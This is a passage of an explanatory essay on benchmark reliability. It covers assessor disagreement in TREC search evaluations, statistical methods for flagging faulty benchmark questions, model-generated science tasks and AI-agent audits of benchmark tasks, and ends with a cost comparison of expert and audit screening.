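NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* gives two reasons why the ranking of systems is stable. Scores are averages over many topics, and most topics have a core of documents that assessors agree are relevant and that systems tend to rank above the doubtful ones. The scores are less stable than the ranking. Voorhees put the practical ceiling for a system at about 65% precision (the share of returned documents that are relevant) and 65% recall (the share of relevant documents that are returned), because people match each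 other's judgements no better than that.

Other benchmarks should have similarly stable rankings if they have many tasks, their systems' scores are well spread out, and disagreements between annotators don't favour any system. But many benchmarks have nothing like the core documents. A system can lose a few of the many judgements for a search topic and still score well, whereas a BIRD task has only one reference result, so a single wrong judgement can turn a pass into a failure.

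Later studies of document search found that system rankings were less stable. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), which covers searching across languages, reports that second assessors rejudged only 28 combinations of topic and language. On one measure, tau was 0.83 for Chinese but 0.65 for another language. A tau of 0.65 means that more than one in six pairs of systems changed order.

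Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's experiment on a 2019 collection with 43 topics and four grades of relevance. Overlap was only 0.15, yet tau was 0.897. Some systems based on language models ranked lower under the new judgements, possibly because years of development on this collection had fitted such systems to the original assessors' opinions. The best systems scored 0.78 to 0.80 on a measure where the new assessors' combined judgements scored 0.81, so at that level the collection can no longer distinguish a better search system from one that predicts the original assessors' preferences.

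### Finding faults in models' answers

A cheap screen can help a builder decide which tasks need an expert's attention. Truong and colleagues start with a table showing which models answered which questions correctly. They assume that the benchmark measures a single ability, and that the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, *z*:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

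If this is right, results on any two questions should be positively correlated, because more able models are more likely to answer both correctly. A question that correlates negatively or only weakly with the others is suspicious. Land and Bikel looked for wrong reference answers in GPQA in a similar way.

Experts reviewed 50 flagged questions from each of nine benchmarks and found faults in up to 84% of them. One question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Two experts would both calculate seven dollars, so an agreement filter in which people judge whether the answers match would miss this fault.

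The 84% is the best of the nine results, and some of these benchmarks had many faults. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were faulty, nearly all because of the grader, so even a reviewer picking questions at random would have found many.

No single statistic found every known fault in GSM8K. The method also needs a varied group of models, because models with similar training can give similar answers, which can hide a fault. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Like Land and Bikel's method, theirs misses a wrong reference answer if the strongest models share the writer's mistake. If every model fails a question, as often happens on a new and difficult benchmark, there is no pattern to analyse.

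Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, propose a statistic that doesn't assume a particular curve. For each pair of questions, they find the non-decreasing function that best predicts the results on one from the results on the other. They then calculate R², the share of the variation that this function explains, and give it a sign, *s*, according to whether the two questions are positively or negatively related. Question *i*'s fit is the average over its pairings with the other questions in a set of *p*:

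Fit(i) = Σ sᵢⱼ R²ᵢⱼ / (p − 1)

Reviewers start with the questions with the lowest fit. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen faulty question ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one.

| Statistic | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New coefficient | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Cohen's kappa between questions | 0.899 | 0.862 | 0.869 |
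| Ordinary correlation | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |

The new coefficient does well but barely improves on simpler ones. This is unsurprising for questions scored only as right or wrong, because R² is then the square of the ordinary correlation when two questions are positively related.

A low fit doesn't show what is wrong with a question, or whether anything is. Hardy and colleagues warn that the method may flag too many questions when a test covers several distinct skills. A sound question about a rare technique can have a low fit because ability on the other questions doesn't predict success on it. Deleting flagged questions without reading them makes the benchmark less varied, as a strict expert filter can.

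### Models as solvers

Repeated attempts by models are closer to independent solving. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a system that generates data-analysis tasks in science. An AI agent writes a question, prepares the data and calculates a reference answer. Three separate runs of the same model then attempt the task without seeing that answer. Another run reads their work and judges whether the question has a single answer that the grader can check.

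However, the system doesn't select for agreement. It rates a task as hard only if none of the three attempts matches the reference answer, and it revises tasks for up to ten rounds to make them both checkable and hard. As with Humanity's Last Exam, a wrong reference answer helps a task qualify as hard. The judge is supposed to catch such errors, but it is the same model that wrote the task, so it may make the same mistakes.

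In one generated task, the solver counts molecules using short genetic barcodes. A revision added sequencing errors to the barcodes, and all three runs then counted misread barcodes as extra molecules. When three runs make the same choice and it conflicts with the reference answer, the reference is normally in doubt. Here the reference was probably right, because the system had added the errors itself and could have recorded the original count.

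Newer models' scores suggest that most of the generated tasks have reachable answers. GPT-6 Astra averages 94.0% on tasks generated by GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5 averages 81.8% on tasks generated by Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks these models fail could be hard or faulty.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 rate the quality of the tasks, although these models had also generated them. Both models gave the generated tasks higher average ratings than human-made ones. But in materials science, they rated the generated answers as harder to check. The two generated sets averaged 3.5 and 3.9 out of 5 for ease of checking, while the human-made set averaged 4.8.

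Generating a question cost between $22 and $114 on average, depending on the field and the model. That is less than GPQA's $200, but it doesn't include the cost of having any expert attempt the question.

### Agents as auditors

Wang and colleagues' system, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses an AI agent to inspect tasks directly. The agent is instructed to imagine five experienced developers who see only the prompt, then judge whether most of them could reliably write a solution that passes the tests. This resembles an agreement filter with imagined experts. Difficult tasks pass the audit if they are clear. A task has a major fault if it omits details that expertise can't supply, or if its tests check for something the prompt doesn't ask for. By this standard, 25.7% of the tasks had a major fault.

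Asking a model to imagine five experts costs far less than hiring them, but all five opinions come from the same model. If it misreads the prompt the same way the task's writer did, the imagined experts will all agree with the reference answer.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had fixed 21 faults without seeing the audit. The agent found 14 of these, or 17 counting partial matches. Human reviewers separately checked 56 major faults that the agent had reported across 12 benchmarks, and fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. Misses and false alarms may roughly cancel out in the overall 25.7%, but a builder still needs to know which tasks to fix.

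The agent also missed faults in SWE-bench Verified. When it read only the task files, it found major or minor faults in 57 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI had found serious faults in 82, so the agent must have missed at least 25 of those. On average, audits without recorded attempts by models found only about 53% of the major faults that the agent found when it had those records.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models audited 50 complex tasks for under $15, though experts still have to check the findings.

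A low price also makes it practical to repeat an audit. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a system for maintaining Terminal-Bench after release, when tasks that depend on live online services can change. In pilot runs, an auditing agent alone did not reliably detect such changes, so the developers added another agent that first collects evidence from the task, records of attempts and users' reports.

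### An audit before the experts

An audit costs much less than a day of an expert's time, so a builder could run it first. In the earlier example, 150 of the 500 day-long draft tasks are faulty. If the audit catches two-thirds of the faulty tasks, and if 73% of the tasks it flags are faulty, the builder drops 100 faulty tasks and 37 sound ones. The builder then has one expert attempt each of the remaining 363.

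| Screening | Cost of experts | Tasks kept | Kept tasks that are sound, separate errors | Kept tasks that are sound, shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two experts, both of whom must match | $636,000 | About 230 | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Audit, then one expert | $290,000 | About 260 | 98.0% | 94.3% |

The last column shows the results if one faulty task in seven tends to mislead experts in the same way, as assumed earlier, and the audit misses all of these. Even then, the audit and one expert do almost as well as two experts, for less than half the cost. The builder could spend part of the $346,000 saved on having experts from a different laboratory or profession solve a random sample of the tasks that passed, to look for errors that both the first expert and the audit missed.
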